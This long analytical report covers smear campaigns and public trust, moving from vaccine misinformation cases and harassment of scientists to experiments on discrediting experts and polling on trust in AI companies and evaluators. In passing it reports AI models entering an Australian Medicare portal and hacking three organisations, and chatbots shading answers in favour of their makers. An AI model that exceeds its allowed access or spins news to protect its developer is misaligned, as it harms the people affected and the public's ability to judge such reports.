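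A 12-point fall matters a great deal because measles is so contagious. Suppose one patient would infect 15 others if nobody were immune. If 92% of people are immune, the patient infects 15 × 0.08 = 1.2 others on average, and outbreaks grow slowly. If 80% are immune, the patient infects three, each of whom infects three more. Real populations are more complicated, since adults are mostly immune and unvaccinated children cluster together, but the danger still rises much faster than the number of refusals.

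England and Wales had 56 confirmed measles cases in 1998 and 1,370 in 2008, the year health officials declared the disease endemic again. In 2012 and 2013, an outbreak around Swansea in Wales led to more than 1,000 reported cases, many of them in teenagers whose parents had turned down the MMR vaccine a decade earlier. By then most parents of new babies were accepting the vaccine again, but that did not protect older children who had missed it.

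The retraction can't have started the recovery, because it came about six years after vaccination reached its lowest point. Deer's first report on the solicitor's money, in early 2004, fits the timing better. Most of Wakefield's co-authors withdrew their support for the paper's interpretation soon afterwards. But the press may have been losing interest by then, which could also explain the recovery.

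### The Pentagon's campaign against Sinovac

In June 2024, Reuters' *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* revealed that the US military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against Chinese medical aid, including the Covid-19 vaccine made by the Chinese company Sinovac. Reuters found at least 300 of these accounts on X, most created in the summer of 2020. They posed as Filipinos and used a Tagalog slogan meaning "China is the virus". One post suggested the vaccine might be rat poison. In Central Asia and the Middle East, the military told Muslims that Chinese vaccines contained pork gelatin. Sinovac denies that its vaccine does.

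China had falsely suggested that an American soldier brought the virus to Wuhan, and American commanders feared that its gifts of masks and vaccines would win it allies. At least six senior State Department officials objected to the campaign. A senior officer who took part told Reuters that those involved had not considered public health: "We were looking at how we could drag China through the mud." Facebook executives warned the Pentagon in the summer of 2020 that they had easily spotted the campaign's accounts. The White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts about Covid continued into the summer.

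By June 2021, when President Rodrigo Duterte threatened to jail people who refused vaccination, only 2.1 million of the Philippines' 114 million people were fully vaccinated. Reuters could not determine how many people saw the Pentagon's posts or whether the posts put anyone off vaccination.

There are at least three other explanations. Sinovac had arrived only in March, and the Philippines had no vaccine industry of its own. Many Filipinos already distrusted China because of its conduct in the South China Sea. And many parents had been frightened when Sanofi announced that its dengue vaccine, introduced in 2016, could make a later case of dengue worse in people who had never had the disease. Separating the campaign's effect from these causes would require a comparison with similar Filipinos whom the campaign did not reach. Nobody has found such a group, because the accounts posted to the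 whole country at once.

The campaign would have had to spread far beyond its followers to explain much of the shortfall. Together the accounts had tens of thousands of followers. If they had 50,000, all real Filipinos who refused the vaccine because of the posts, that would be 0.07% of the 70 million people the government hoped to vaccinate. The campaign could have deterred more people than that, because others may have seen shared posts or heard the rumours from friends.

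The Pentagon later admitted the campaign to the Philippine government, according to The Star's *US admits to Philippines it made ‘missteps’ in secret anti-vax propaganda effort* (2024). The Express Tribune quotes a document that describes the campaign as "misaligned with our priorities". Anyone trying to persuade Filipinos that Americans lie about vaccines can now cite a real example.

### True and false accusations

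| Case | Damaging claim | Was it true? | Change in vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan | Vaccinators were spying for the CIA, and vaccines sterilise Muslims | The first was true of one drive; the second was false | About 11 points worse for polio in districts with strong Islamist support than in those with weak support |
| Britain | MMR causes autism | False | From about 92% to 80% of two-year-olds in England |
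| Philippines | China's vaccine was fake or dangerous | False, though it was less effective than the leading American ones | Unknown |

These cases don't show that true accusations always do more damage than false ones. The MMR claim was false, yet the fall in vaccination in England was as large as the gap in Pakistan. Fazze's forged vaccine "leak" was also false, but it failed. The better evidence comes from within Pakistan, where the same groups spread the same sterilisation story before and after July 2011. Vaccination began to fall faster in Islamist districts only after those groups could add a true accusation.

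Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found larger falls in vaccination where more people got their news from informal sources, such as religious leaders, and distrusted the mainstream media. The mainstream media had reported the ruse widely but defended vaccines. This suggests that the true story did most of its harm by making false ones believable. The evidence is only suggestive, because the survey of news habits dates from 2013. The Taliban had also increased their propaganda, so parents may have responded partly to hearing more of it.

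An attacker therefore probably gains most when there is real misconduct to point to. Without it, a liar needs another source of credibility. Wakefield had one, but the anonymous accounts in the Philippines had little credibility of their own. Accusations based on real misconduct are also much harder to rebut. Pakistani officials could say that polio drops were safe, but they could not deny that a vaccinator had worked for the CIA.

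An AI developer's first defence against smears is to behave well, and its second is to admit faults before someone else reveals them. It took almost three months for an Australian agency to learn that an OpenAI model had entered its Medicare portal. A forger could use that real delay to make people more likely to believe a fake memo about OpenAI hiding a second, worse accident. If OpenAI had told the agency within a day, its record of candour would have made the same memo harder to believe.

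Good conduct gives only partial protection against distrust. Sanofi itself disclosed the problem with its dengue vaccine, but Filipinos still lost trust in other vaccines. The Pakistani polio workers suffered for what the CIA had done, though they had done nothing wrong. Similarly, one AI company's cover-up could discredit its more honest rivals. A closer parallel to the Pakistani case would be an intelligence agency using a safety test as cover for stealing a foreign developer's secrets. Other developers would then have good reason to refuse even honest evaluators.

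### Harassment of the people who answer

Despite years of attacks on vaccine researchers in the United States, about seven in ten Americans trust them, roughly as many as trust other scientists, according to Scientific American's *Americans trust vaccine researchers as much as other scientists, poll finds*. But even when harassment doesn't change anyone's opinion of a scientist, it can do harm if the scientist stops speaking in public.

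In 2021 the journal *Nature* surveyed 321 scientists who had commented publicly on Covid-19. Times Higher Education's *Covid experts get violent threats after speaking out on pandemic* (2021) reports that 22% had received threats of physical or sexual violence, 15% had received death threats, and six people had been physically attacked. Those abused most often were the most likely to say that it had greatly affected their willingness to talk to the media. Yet 85% of respondents described their dealings with the media as always or mostly positive.

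*Nature* found most of its respondents through science media centres, which put journalists in touch with experts, and scientists chose whether to reply. The BBC's *Covid* therefore warns that the survey can't show the scale of the abuse. If threatened scientists were three times as likely to reply as others, a result of 22% would mean that only about 9% of the scientists contacted had received threats. The survey may also undercount threats, because scientists who had already left public life because of abuse were less likely to be on a media centre's list.

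*Scientists endure a pandemic of abuse*, written for The Medical Republic by the reporter who conducted the survey, gives more direct evidence that scientists were falling silent. Some had begun to decline interviews, and science media organisations could not hold their usual briefings on the origins of the virus because experts were afraid of becoming targets. Andrew Hill, a British pharmacologist, had favourably reviewed ivermectin, an anti-parasite drug, as a treatment for Covid-19, but changed his mind after discovering that some of the data was unreliable. Abusers sent him pictures of coffins and hanged Nazis and drove him off social media. Other researchers could see that he had been abused for responding to bad data as a scientist should.

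Later surveys give a mixed picture, partly because their respondents differ. *Physician and Biomedical Scientist Harassment on Social Media During the COVID-19 Pandemic* found that 64% of 359 American doctors, scientists and trainees reported harassment over their comments on the pandemic, but the researchers had recruited them through Twitter in 2022. HIIG (2026), a Berlin research institute, summarises a representative survey of more than 2,600 German academics and describes incidents as the exception. This is compatible with *Nature*'s findings, since most academics never discuss vaccines on television.

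Many scientists responded to attacks by engaging with the public more, according to Elephant in the Lab, a blog about research. For *Public backlash against science communicators*, Mede and Volk (2026) interviewed 15 university press officers and other communicators in nine countries. The interviewees had seen scientists censor themselves, though rarely completely or permanently. But Tenove, Tworek and Mathews (2026) argue in *Online Harassment Is Silencing Health Experts When We Most Need Them* that abuse is deterring Canadian vaccine experts from speaking out, just after Canada lost the measles elimination status it had held since 1998.

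Harassment probably silences a minority of scientists, concentrated in the most contested subjects. In a large field, someone else can usually speak. But perhaps only a dozen outsiders have tested a particular AI model for a particular danger. If threats persuade three or four of them to stay quiet, a journalist on a deadline may find nobody who can say whether the developer's account is true.

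## Experiments on discrediting experts and repairing the damage

Pakistani parents heard a true accusation, a false one and a lot of other news at around the same time, so nobody can say exactly how much each mattered. Experimenters can separate such influences by randomly assigning which accusation each participant reads, but they lose some realism because participants usually read a few sentences about fictional people.

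### Which accusations work

In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims* (2018), Barnes, Johnston and colleagues gave 439 American college students a list of short scientific claims, each from a named researcher. One claim was that a Dr. Martinez had found that a chemical in a foot powder lowers the risk of some cancers. The claims were fictitious or obscure, so hardly any students would already have had an opinion. Some claims stood alone, and others came with an extra sentence attacking the evidence, the researcher or both. The students rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose). They were told to judge whether the claim was true, not whether they liked the researcher. Barnes and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 199 adults from an online panel.

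| What readers learned about the researcher | Students' loss of support for the claim (points) | Adults' loss of support (points) |
|---|---|---|
| An ethics committee found invented data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| An ethics committee found invented data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The study had a serious flaw, such as no control group | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The researcher had a financial interest in the result | 0.59 | 0.83 |
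| Many colleagues consider the researcher sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| The researcher's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The first four attacks lowered support by about 0.4 to 0.65 standard deviations, a moderate effect by psychologists' standards, and the differences among the four were not statistically significant. The last two had no reliable effect. Barnes and colleagues had expected attacks on the evidence to do more damage than attacks on the person, but learning that a researcher had taken a company's money did about as much harm as learning that the researcher had made up the data.

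One explanation they offer is that people care more about an expert's honesty than about the expert's cleverness. This may be right, but the accusations also came from different sources. Investigators from the National Science Foundation's ethics committee had established the misconduct, while the charge of sloppiness was only the opinion of unnamed colleagues. Readers may have dismissed the second as gossip. Real smears often come from anonymous accounts, and the experiment doesn't show how well an accusation of fraud works without a credible source.

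It also doesn't show that the participants were gullible. Someone who invented data once may do it again, so a sensible person would lower their confidence after reading about the fabrication.

The result on conflicts of interest is the most worrying one for AI evaluators. An evaluator may take money from the developers it depends on for access. An opponent could truthfully point this out but omit that the contract lets the evaluator publish bad results. If readers respond as they did to Dr. Martinez, this accusation could reduce their belief in the evaluator as much as a forged confession of fraud would, and the opponent could defend it much more easily if challenged. The same accusation would hurt a developer less, because everybody already knows that it profits from its own products.

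### Whether trust is lost faster than it is gained

The psychologist Paul Slovic provided the best-known experimental support for the common belief that trust takes years to build and a moment to destroy. Slovic (1993) called this the asymmetry principle in *Perceived risk, trust, and democracy*. In Slovic's survey, 103 people read 45 possible news items about a nuclear power plant in their community and rated how much each would raise or lower their trust in its managers. The plant was fictitious, and participants had to treat each item as though it were the only one, according to the archived description in Slovic (1998), *Role of Trust in Risk Perception and Risk Management, April 1992*.

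On a scale from −7 to +7, the bad news items lowered trust by 4.73 points on average and the good ones raised it by 3.07. Bad news therefore had about one and a half times the effect of good news.

The size of the gap also depends on which items are on the list. The bad ones included falsified records and employees drunk on the job, while the good ones included adequate record keeping and an evacuation plan. Most people would expect any nuclear plant to have both, so learning that one does gives them little reason to change their minds.

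*Information Specificity and Hazard Risk Potential as Moderators of Trust Asymmetry* (White and Eiser, 2005) reanalyzed Slovic's data, separating single events from general policies, such as careful selection and training of staff. For events, bad news moved trust by 5.10 points and good news by 2.50. Most of this asymmetry disappeared for policies, where bad ones moved trust by 4.35 points and good ones by 3.64. In a second study designed to test this, good and bad policies at a nuclear plant had almost the same effect on trust. For a drug company, good policies of the same kinds had more effect than bad ones.

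People's existing views also affect how they respond to news. Poortinga and Pidgeon (2004), in *Trust, the Asymmetry Principle, and the Role of Prior Beliefs*, surveyed 396 people in Britain about genetically modified food. Those with a clear view for or against it interpreted events to fit that view. Only people in the middle still gave more weight to bad news than to good news. Cvetkovich, Siegrist and colleagues (2002), in *New Information and Social Trust*, found that people who distrusted an industry trusted it less than others did after both good and bad news.

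Eiser and two colleagues surveyed people about nuclear power shortly before the Chernobyl accident of 1986 and contacted the same people again afterwards. *A Psychological Approach to Understanding how Trust is Built and Lost* (Eiser and White, 2006) reports that opinion turned only modestly against nuclear power, including a plant about 16 km away. People's opinions before the accident were the best predictor of their opinions after it. One forged memo about an AI developer probably won't transform people's opinions either.

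But a modest average change can hide larger changes among undecided people, and there are likely to be many of them when few people have heard of the evaluator under attack. The asymmetry principle is probably about right for this group. Even so, White and Eiser's results suggest that an evaluator would build more trust by adopting a standing policy, such as publishing every finding on a fixed schedule, than by publicizing one good piece of work.

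### When the guilty call true evidence fake

Denials can mislead people too, not just accusations. Once people know that forgeries are common, a guilty person can more easily dismiss real evidence as a forgery. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this the liar's dividend, according to the Brennan Center.

In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) tested whether politicians benefit from falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake. In five experiments between February 2021 and November 2022, a total of 15,287 American adults either read about or watched a video of a real scandal in which one of four politicians, two from each party, had said something offensive or embarrassing. In most of the experiments, participants then saw either no response from the politician or an invented statement that the story was false. One version stressed that nobody can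 tell what is true any more, and the other blamed the politician's opponents and appealed to supporters.

Among people who had read about the scandal, both versions raised support for the politician, the first by 0.17 standard deviations and the second by 0.21 across the experiments. In the first experiment, 44% of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who saw a false denial. Members of the other party also became less opposed, so party loyalty does not fully explain the effect.

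Video was much harder to deny than text. Three of four tests found no reliable benefit from denying a video. In the fourth, in November 2022, the appeal to supporters gained the politician 0.14 standard deviations. It is unclear why. That experiment took place just after an election, when people may have felt more partisan, and more participants had heard of deepfakes than in 2021. Comparing video with text was also slightly unfair to the liars in the video groups, who had to claim that somebody had built a deepfake, while the others only had to say that a written story was untrue.

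There is weaker evidence that the denials worked by making people doubt the story. Early experiments, which asked a vague question about belief, found little evidence of this. The last one asked whether the politician "really said" the words, and 44% thought so when the politician didn't respond, compared with 35% or 36% after a denial. Some participants apparently believed the story and still liked the politician better for fighting back.

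Mentioning fakes may not be necessary. Another of the experiments compared the claim of misinformation with an apology and with a plain denial. The claim did better than the apology by 0.10 standard deviations but better than the plain denial by only 0.06, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Politicians denied true stories long before deepfakes existed, and Schiff and colleagues acknowledge that the dividend may be no larger today than it used to be.

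An AI developer facing a genuine leak would be well placed to benefit from calling it fake. The leak would probably be a memo, a log or a chat transcript, and the politicians found text easiest to deny. The developer could support its denial by pointing to real forgeries and influence operations against AI companies. It has no political party to rally, but it could rally investors and enthusiasts by blaming a rival or a foreign government.

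The more forged memos there are, the more easily a developer can deny a genuine one. Suppose that 80 of 100 leaked memos about AI developers are genuine. Someone who knows only this should give a new memo an 80% chance of being real, and the developer's denial shouldn't change that much. If forgers then add 60 fakes, only 80 of the 160 memos are genuine, and the same person should give the next one a 50% chance. A guilty developer benefits from this 30-point drop without doing anything. An innocent developer benefits equally, but an employee who leaks a true document is less likely to be believed. People who forge evidence against a company they consider dangerous may therefore help protect it from exposure.

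Video may not remain an exception for long. Schiff and colleagues finished their experiments before convincing video generators were widely available, and viewers in 2026 have much better reason to wonder whether a clip is real.

Some people will ask a chatbot whether to take a leak seriously, and the chatbot may come from the company concerned. *Corporate Loyalty* (2026) reports a study, with a preregistered analysis plan, in which models from xAI, DeepSeek, Anthropic and OpenAI discussed news articles about various companies' controversies. The models tended to be more favourable to their own makers than to other companies. This pattern is very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.00001), but the p-value doesn't show how large the bias is. The published examples are among the most favourable answers. In one, an OpenAI model advised a user not to "make this an OpenAI scandal". Even an unintended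 bias can help a developer that is denying something true.

### Corrections and admissions

In a further experiment by the same three political scientists, fact-checking eliminated the politicians' gains from the liar's dividend. This is encouraging, but a politician's public remarks are much easier to check than a memo from inside an AI company.

Correcting a false accusation is hard because people go on using information they know to be wrong. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. In the standard experiment, people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report says that a cupboard contained cans of paint and gas cylinders, and a later one says that the cupboard was empty. Most readers remember the correction, but many still mention the paint when asked why there was so much smoke. The correction works better if it includes evidence of another cause,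 such as arson, because readers can then replace the explanation they have lost.

A developer targeted by a forged memo should therefore do more than prove the memo false. If the memo claimed to explain why a safety test was missing from the company's published results, readers will still want to know the real reason. The company should give that reason and say who forged the memo, if that is known.

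When an accusation is true, the company can admit it or hide it, and the experimental results on which works better seem at first to conflict. Schiff and colleagues found that politicians did better by lying than by apologising, while Eiser and White found that hiding mistakes was the worst thing managers could do.

In one of Eiser and White's experiments, about 64 people rated eight events at a nuclear plant. The events varied in whether there was a danger, whether the managers had seen one, and whether they had told the public. On a scale from −3 to +3, trust rose by an average of 0.22 points when the managers were open and fell by 0.80 when they were not. By far the largest loss came when managers missed a real danger and concealed it. The loss was much smaller when they admitted having ignored signs of corrosion that led to a toxic leak.

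More surprisingly, managers who shut down the plant and warned residents because of an alarm that turned out to be faulty gained trust, and slightly more of it than managers who gave a correct warning. This is good news for a developer or evaluator that hesitates to report a danger it isn't sure of, as long as false alarms are infrequent. Eiser and White tested only one false alarm at a time, and they mention the problem of repeated false alarms themselves, citing the boy who cried wolf.

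The two findings on lying are compatible, because the nuclear plant's imaginary neighbours knew about the cover-up and the politicians' audience did not. Lying protects trust only while it goes undiscovered. Suppose a developer loses 1 unit of trust by admitting a fault, 3 if a cover-up is exposed, and none if the cover-up succeeds. If it cares only about its reputation, it should hide the fault when the chance of exposure is below one in three. These figures are invented, and different ones would change the threshold, but hiding the fault would still be the better choice if exposure were unlikely enough. Attacks that discredit journalists, whistleblowers and evaluators lower the chance of exposure, so they can make concealment worthwhile for a company that would otherwise have admitted the fault.

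An exposed cover-up may also reduce trust in people who had no part in it. In a related experiment, participants who read that a doctor had wrongly judged a situation to be safe lost trust in that doctor and, to a smaller extent, in doctors generally. Eiser and White call these results preliminary. If trust in AI evaluators works the same way, one evaluator's hidden mistake would reduce trust in the others, and a believable forgery about one could do the same.

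### Warning people in advance

Corrections arrive late and work only partly, so some psychologists prefer to warn people before they meet a false claim. They call this inoculation because it resembles vaccination. People see a weakened form of the misleading argument and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Much of the research concerns climate change, where a typical warning explains how campaigners use unqualified "experts" to make scientists look divided. Such warnings usually reduce the effect of the false claim but seldom eliminate it, and the protection tends to wear off.

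For AI, a specific warning might show people how forgers fake or crop chat transcripts, so they could remember these methods when they next see an alarming screenshot.

A general warning that the internet is full of fakes is more dangerous than a specific warning, since it may also lead people to doubt true information. Suppose people believe 70% of genuine leaks and 50% of forged ones, and a general warning lowers these figures to 50% and 30%. They now fall for fewer forgeries but are no better at telling the two apart, since the gap is still 20 points. A specific warning might leave them believing 68% of genuine leaks and 30% of forged ones. Both warnings would look equally successful in an experiment that tested only forged leaks, because belief in those falls to 30% in each case.

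Schiff and colleagues found that hearing a politician claim "fake news" once did not lower people's trust in the media compared with hearing nothing. This offers some reassurance, but only a quarter to a third of participants trusted the media to begin with, so trust had little room to fall.

When a developer warns the public about forged leaks, the advice is sound, but it also prepares people to disbelieve the next genuine leak. The warning would be better coming from someone who doesn't benefit from that disbelief, and best if it included a way to check whether a leak is real.

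### The few experiments on AI companies

Few researchers have run experiments like these on AI companies, and the existing ones mostly test what makes people trust a company, not what destroys their trust. In a survey experiment, 3,002 people judged firms whose features the researchers varied, including whether the firm's AI had been audited. People judged firms more favorably if the AI had been audited, but an internal audit helped less than an external one.

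Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, described imaginary companies by five features, each with three levels, giving 243 combinations. Each participant rated 40 of them, the first 13 as practice. Transparency and benevolence mattered most. The researchers used "benevolence" to mean that a company considered how its technology would benefit society and listened to its customers. People also preferred companies that followed national or international standards to those with only internal ones. The quality of the training data and the technology's performance mattered less.

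Participants in such experiments know that the description of the company is accurate, because the experimenter wrote it. Outside the laboratory, the company itself usually claims to be transparent and to listen to its customers, and the public has to decide whether to believe those claims. Prissé and colleagues therefore show that people value these qualities, but not that a company can win back trust by claiming to have them.

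Openness can also reduce trust. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) summarises 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less, apparently because others considered their work less legitimate. The experiments concern people who use AI, not the companies that make it, but they give reason to doubt that disclosure is always rewarded. An AI developer that publishes more of its failures than its rivals do might look worse than them, at least until someone exposes the rivals' failures.

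Nearly all the experiments in this field measure opinions minutes after a single message. A smear campaign lasts for months, and its effect could build with repetition or fade as people get bored. Barnes and colleagues, who ran the foot powder experiment, have asked for replications with different materials and methods. Siegrist (2021), in *Trust and Risk Perception*, concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked, and that most studies are surveys that reveal little about causes. Participants in the experiments are also members of the public or students, but the person whose trust matters most may be an official deciding whether to act on an evaluator's warning.

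Some of these gaps would be easy to fill. Researchers could show officials a series of accusations against an imaginary evaluator and then ask which of its warnings they would investigate. A realistic test of a lasting smear would be harder to run ethically. Researchers must tell participants the truth afterward, as Schiff and colleagues did at the end of their survey, but measuring the effect of an uncorrected forgery over six months would require leaving people deceived about a real company for that long.

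## How much the public trusts AI companies and independent experts

Experiments show how far an accusation can lower trust, but the damage also depends on how much trust people already had. Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 suggest that most Americans have little trust in AI companies and considerably more in independent experts.

### Trust in the companies

The largest survey is the Public Record, from the AI company Anthropic. For its first results (Anthropic, 2026), the pollster YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online between November 1 and December 11, 2025. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. By comparison, 20% trusted the federal government and 43% trusted independent experts.

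Anthropic was asking about its own industry, and it chose the questions and which results to publish. It had no obvious reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies. It had more to gain from the high figure for independent experts, because it was calling for mandatory independent safety testing when it released the results. But Gallup had found a similar preference in 2025. In *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, Vigers and Lall report that 72% of Americans thought independent experts should test AI systems for safety before release, compared with 48% for the government and 37% for the companies themselves.

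Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults between February 17 and 23, 2026. It asked how much confidence they had "in U.S. companies to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly", and 59% answered "not too much" or "none". Another 25% had some, and 8% had a great deal or quite a bit. A larger share, 67%, had little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence (AI) effectively".

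The figure for companies was also 59% in August 2024, but the parties have since moved in opposite directions. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share with little or no confidence in companies fell from 60% to 53% among Republicans and rose from 59% to 65% among Democrats. The share with little or no confidence in government regulation fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans and rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats. The presidency changed parties between the two surveys, so many people were probably judging the president as much as the regulators.

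Scores for individual companies show the same split. For the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of corporate reputations, 18,523 Americans rated well-known companies between February 13 and March 3, with about 325 ratings for each company (Axios, 2026). OpenAI ranked 68th, as it had in 2024 (Axios, *X vs. Nvidia*, 2024). But Republicans scored it 12 points higher than Democrats did, up from 1 point higher in 2024 (Axios, *GOP embraces AI over Dems*, 2026). The average gap for the ten best-rated companies was 2.3 points (The Harris Poll, *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings*, 2026).

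Anthropic, which was new to the poll (The Washington Times, 2026), ranked 15th and had a gap of only 1 point. But the score also covers things other than trust, such as how well the business seems to be doing, and people rate only companies they say they know. Few people know Anthropic. *The AI Trust Report* (Laughlin, 2026) cites polling by Morning Consult in which 73% of Americans had no opinion of it.

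Bentley University and Gallup have asked about businesses' use of AI every year since 2023. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that 27% of Americans trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025 but still above the 2023 and 2024 levels. Among adults under 30, trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops* quotes the question as "Do you trust businesses to use AI responsibly?", which covers banks and supermarkets as well as AI developers. That may be one reason why Republicans' trust fell from 41% to 35% on this measure, even though Pew found them more confident in AI companies than two years before.

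### Deciding, behaving responsibly and telling the truth

Someone who doesn't trust AI companies to make decisions about AI might still believe one that announced a dangerous fault in its model, just as a patient may believe a drug company's warning about a side effect without wanting the company to decide which drugs are legal. Anthropic measured trust to make decisions about AI, and Pew measured confidence in responsible conduct. When a developer or an evaluator issues a warning, it matters most whether people think it is telling the truth, but pollsters rarely ask about that.

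For *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025), the public relations firm Edelman asked about 1,000 people in each of five countries how much they trusted various groups "to tell you the truth about generative AI". The survey ran from October 17 to 27, 2025. In the United States, 53% trusted scientists or AI researchers, 27% trusted chief executives and 24% trusted government leaders. Friends and family were the most trusted group, at 71%. These results are only a rough guide to how people would receive a warning, because the question covered chief executives of all kinds, and many AI researchers work for AI companies.

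| Survey | Question | Companies | Government | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust to make decisions about AI | 15% | 20% | 43% |
| Pew Research Center | At least some confidence that companies will develop AI responsibly, or that government will regulate it effectively | 33% | 25% | – |
| Gallup | Trust to use AI responsibly | 27% (all businesses) | – | – |
| Edelman | Trust to tell the truth about generative AI | 27% (chief executives) | 24% | 53% (scientists or AI researchers) |

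Morning Consult surveyed 1,048 American adults on May 6, 2026. Only 13% agreed that AI companies are upfront about the limitations and risks of their products, and 12% agreed that the companies' leaders are generally credible and trustworthy.

The other 87% did not all say that the companies hide risks. Only 33% of respondents agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns, so at least 54% endorsed neither statement. None of these surveys distinguishes people who think companies hide dangers from people who think companies invent them for publicity, although the second group would be less likely to believe a warning.

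Wording alone can change survey results substantially. In spring 2025, 31% of Americans told the pollster Ipsos that they trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, while 44% told Pew that they trusted it to regulate AI effectively. Both figures are in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Morning Consult got opposite results from two of its own questions. When it asked whether "AI companies" could be trusted to use AI responsibly, the share saying no was 14 points larger than the share saying yes. When it asked about ten AI brands by name, trust exceeded distrust by an average of 8.5 points in April 2026. Comparing percentages from different surveys is therefore risky. Comparisons within a survey are safer, and both Anthropic and Edelman found much more trust in experts than in companies.

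### Outside the United States

Americans were the least likely to trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly in the Ipsos survey, which covered 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025. The average across countries was 54%, and Singapore had the highest share at 81%. Fewer people, 48%, trusted that companies using AI would protect their data, according to Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*.

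In Edelman's poll, 60% of people in Britain trusted scientists or AI researchers to tell the truth about generative AI and 32% trusted chief executives, a gap of 28 points. The gap was 22 points in Germany (55% and 33%), 18 in Brazil, where 54% trusted chief executives, and 4 in China (87% and 83%). Some Chinese respondents may have been cautious about criticising powerful people to a pollster, but it is hard to explain Brazil's 54% that way.

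Morning Consult surveyed trust in ChatGPT in 28 countries. Trust exceeded distrust by 80 points in Nigeria and 73 in India, compared with 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. A forged leak about OpenAI could destroy much more trust in Nigeria or India than in Canada. Most known campaigns against AI companies and their critics targeted Americans, who trust ChatGPT less than Nigerians and Indians do.

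### Whether companies have any trust left to lose

Only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about AI, while 43% trust independent experts, so a smear campaign could reduce trust in the experts by more. If a campaign persuaded one in five of the people who trust its target to stop, trust in AI companies would fall by 3 percentage points, to 12%, and trust in independent experts by about 9 points, to about 34%.

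This argument works better for AI companies as a group than for any one of them. In March and April 2026, 44% of Americans had no opinion of OpenAI, while 17% of adults trusted Anthropic and 9% distrusted it. For many of the rest, a forged memo could be the first thing they learned about Anthropic. Distrust could also deepen without changing the widely quoted 59%, if the 38% of Americans who told Pew they had "not too much" confidence in AI companies moved to "none".

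Trust also depends on who speaks for a company. In a survey of 26 countries, 66% of people trusted a company's technical experts to tell the truth about new technologies, and 51% trusted chief executives (Edelman, 2024). The question was not about AI, but the result suggests that a developer's safety researchers may have more credibility than its chief executive, and so more credibility to lose.

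### Why evaluators are probably the more damaging target

Many people look to outsiders because they distrust AI companies. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a July survey of 1,690 adults, 89% supported independent review of the most powerful AI systems before deployment, and only 9% thought that rules drafted by the industry were designed mainly to protect the public. If these people also came to distrust the reviewers, many would have no one left to trust. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a poll of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that one in five already trusted no one for guidance on AI safety. University researchers were among the most trusted sources.

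However, the phrase "independent experts" is flattering because it describes the experts as independent and knowledgeable, the two things an attacker would dispute. None of these pollsters asked about METR or the British government's AI Security Institute, and most people have probably never heard of either. The 43% is better understood as the trust an evaluator could earn if people accepted that it was independent.

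An attacker can therefore discredit an evaluator by persuading people that it isn't an independent expert, for instance by pointing to its contracts with developers. In the foot powder experiment, a financial conflict of interest did about as much damage as invented data. Such an attack could ruin an evaluator's reputation even if the share of Americans who say they trust independent experts stayed at 43%.

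Trust in experts could also split along party lines, as trust in OpenAI did within two years. *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) reports an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults in which Republicans and Democrats saw similar risks in AI but differed in how far they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. If an attacker linked an evaluator to one party, the other party's supporters might trust it much less.

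On balance, attacks on evaluators do more damage than attacks on AI companies, at least where officials and journalists already rely on evaluators. The surveys only partly support this, because they measure how much people value independence but not how much they trust the organisations that now do the testing.

### Why falling trust is not evidence of a campaign

Morning Consult's average net trust score for the ten AI brands (the share of people who trust them minus the share who distrust them) rose from 6.2 points in January 2025 to 12.1 in October, then fell to 8.5 by April 2026. The decline began around the time of the first known covert campaigns. The fake accounts complaining about stolen ChatGPT data appeared in late 2025, and Acutus went online that December.

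The timing is probably a coincidence. Laughlin points to other bad news from the same months, including layoffs attributed to AI, mental-health and privacy incidents involving chatbots, and the spread of deepfakes. To cause a 3.6-point fall on their own, the campaigns would have had to move about 1.8% of American adults, or nearly five million people, from trusting the average brand to distrusting it, but the fake accounts had few or no followers. OpenAI, the company they accused, lost 2.2 points over the year to April, while xAI and Perplexity each lost more than 5 points without any known campaign against them.

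Public trust in AI companies had fallen before any of these campaigns, as belief in global warming had before the theft of the climate emails. Axios' *Public trust in AI is sinking across the board* (2024) reported that Americans' trust in AI companies had dropped from 50% to 35% in five years.

Steady trust figures don't prove that a campaign failed. With samples as large as Pew's, a change between two surveys has to exceed about 2.3 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. A campaign that turned 1% of American adults, more than two and a half million people, against AI companies would probably go unnoticed. So would one that angered one political party and led the other to support the company.

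To measure a campaign's effect, pollsters would need to question the same people before and after it, and separate its effect from that of accurate news. Anthropic plans to repeat its survey regularly, with late 2025 as the baseline. If trust in AI companies is lower next time, one possible reason will be the accurate reports that Anthropic's models hacked three organisations.

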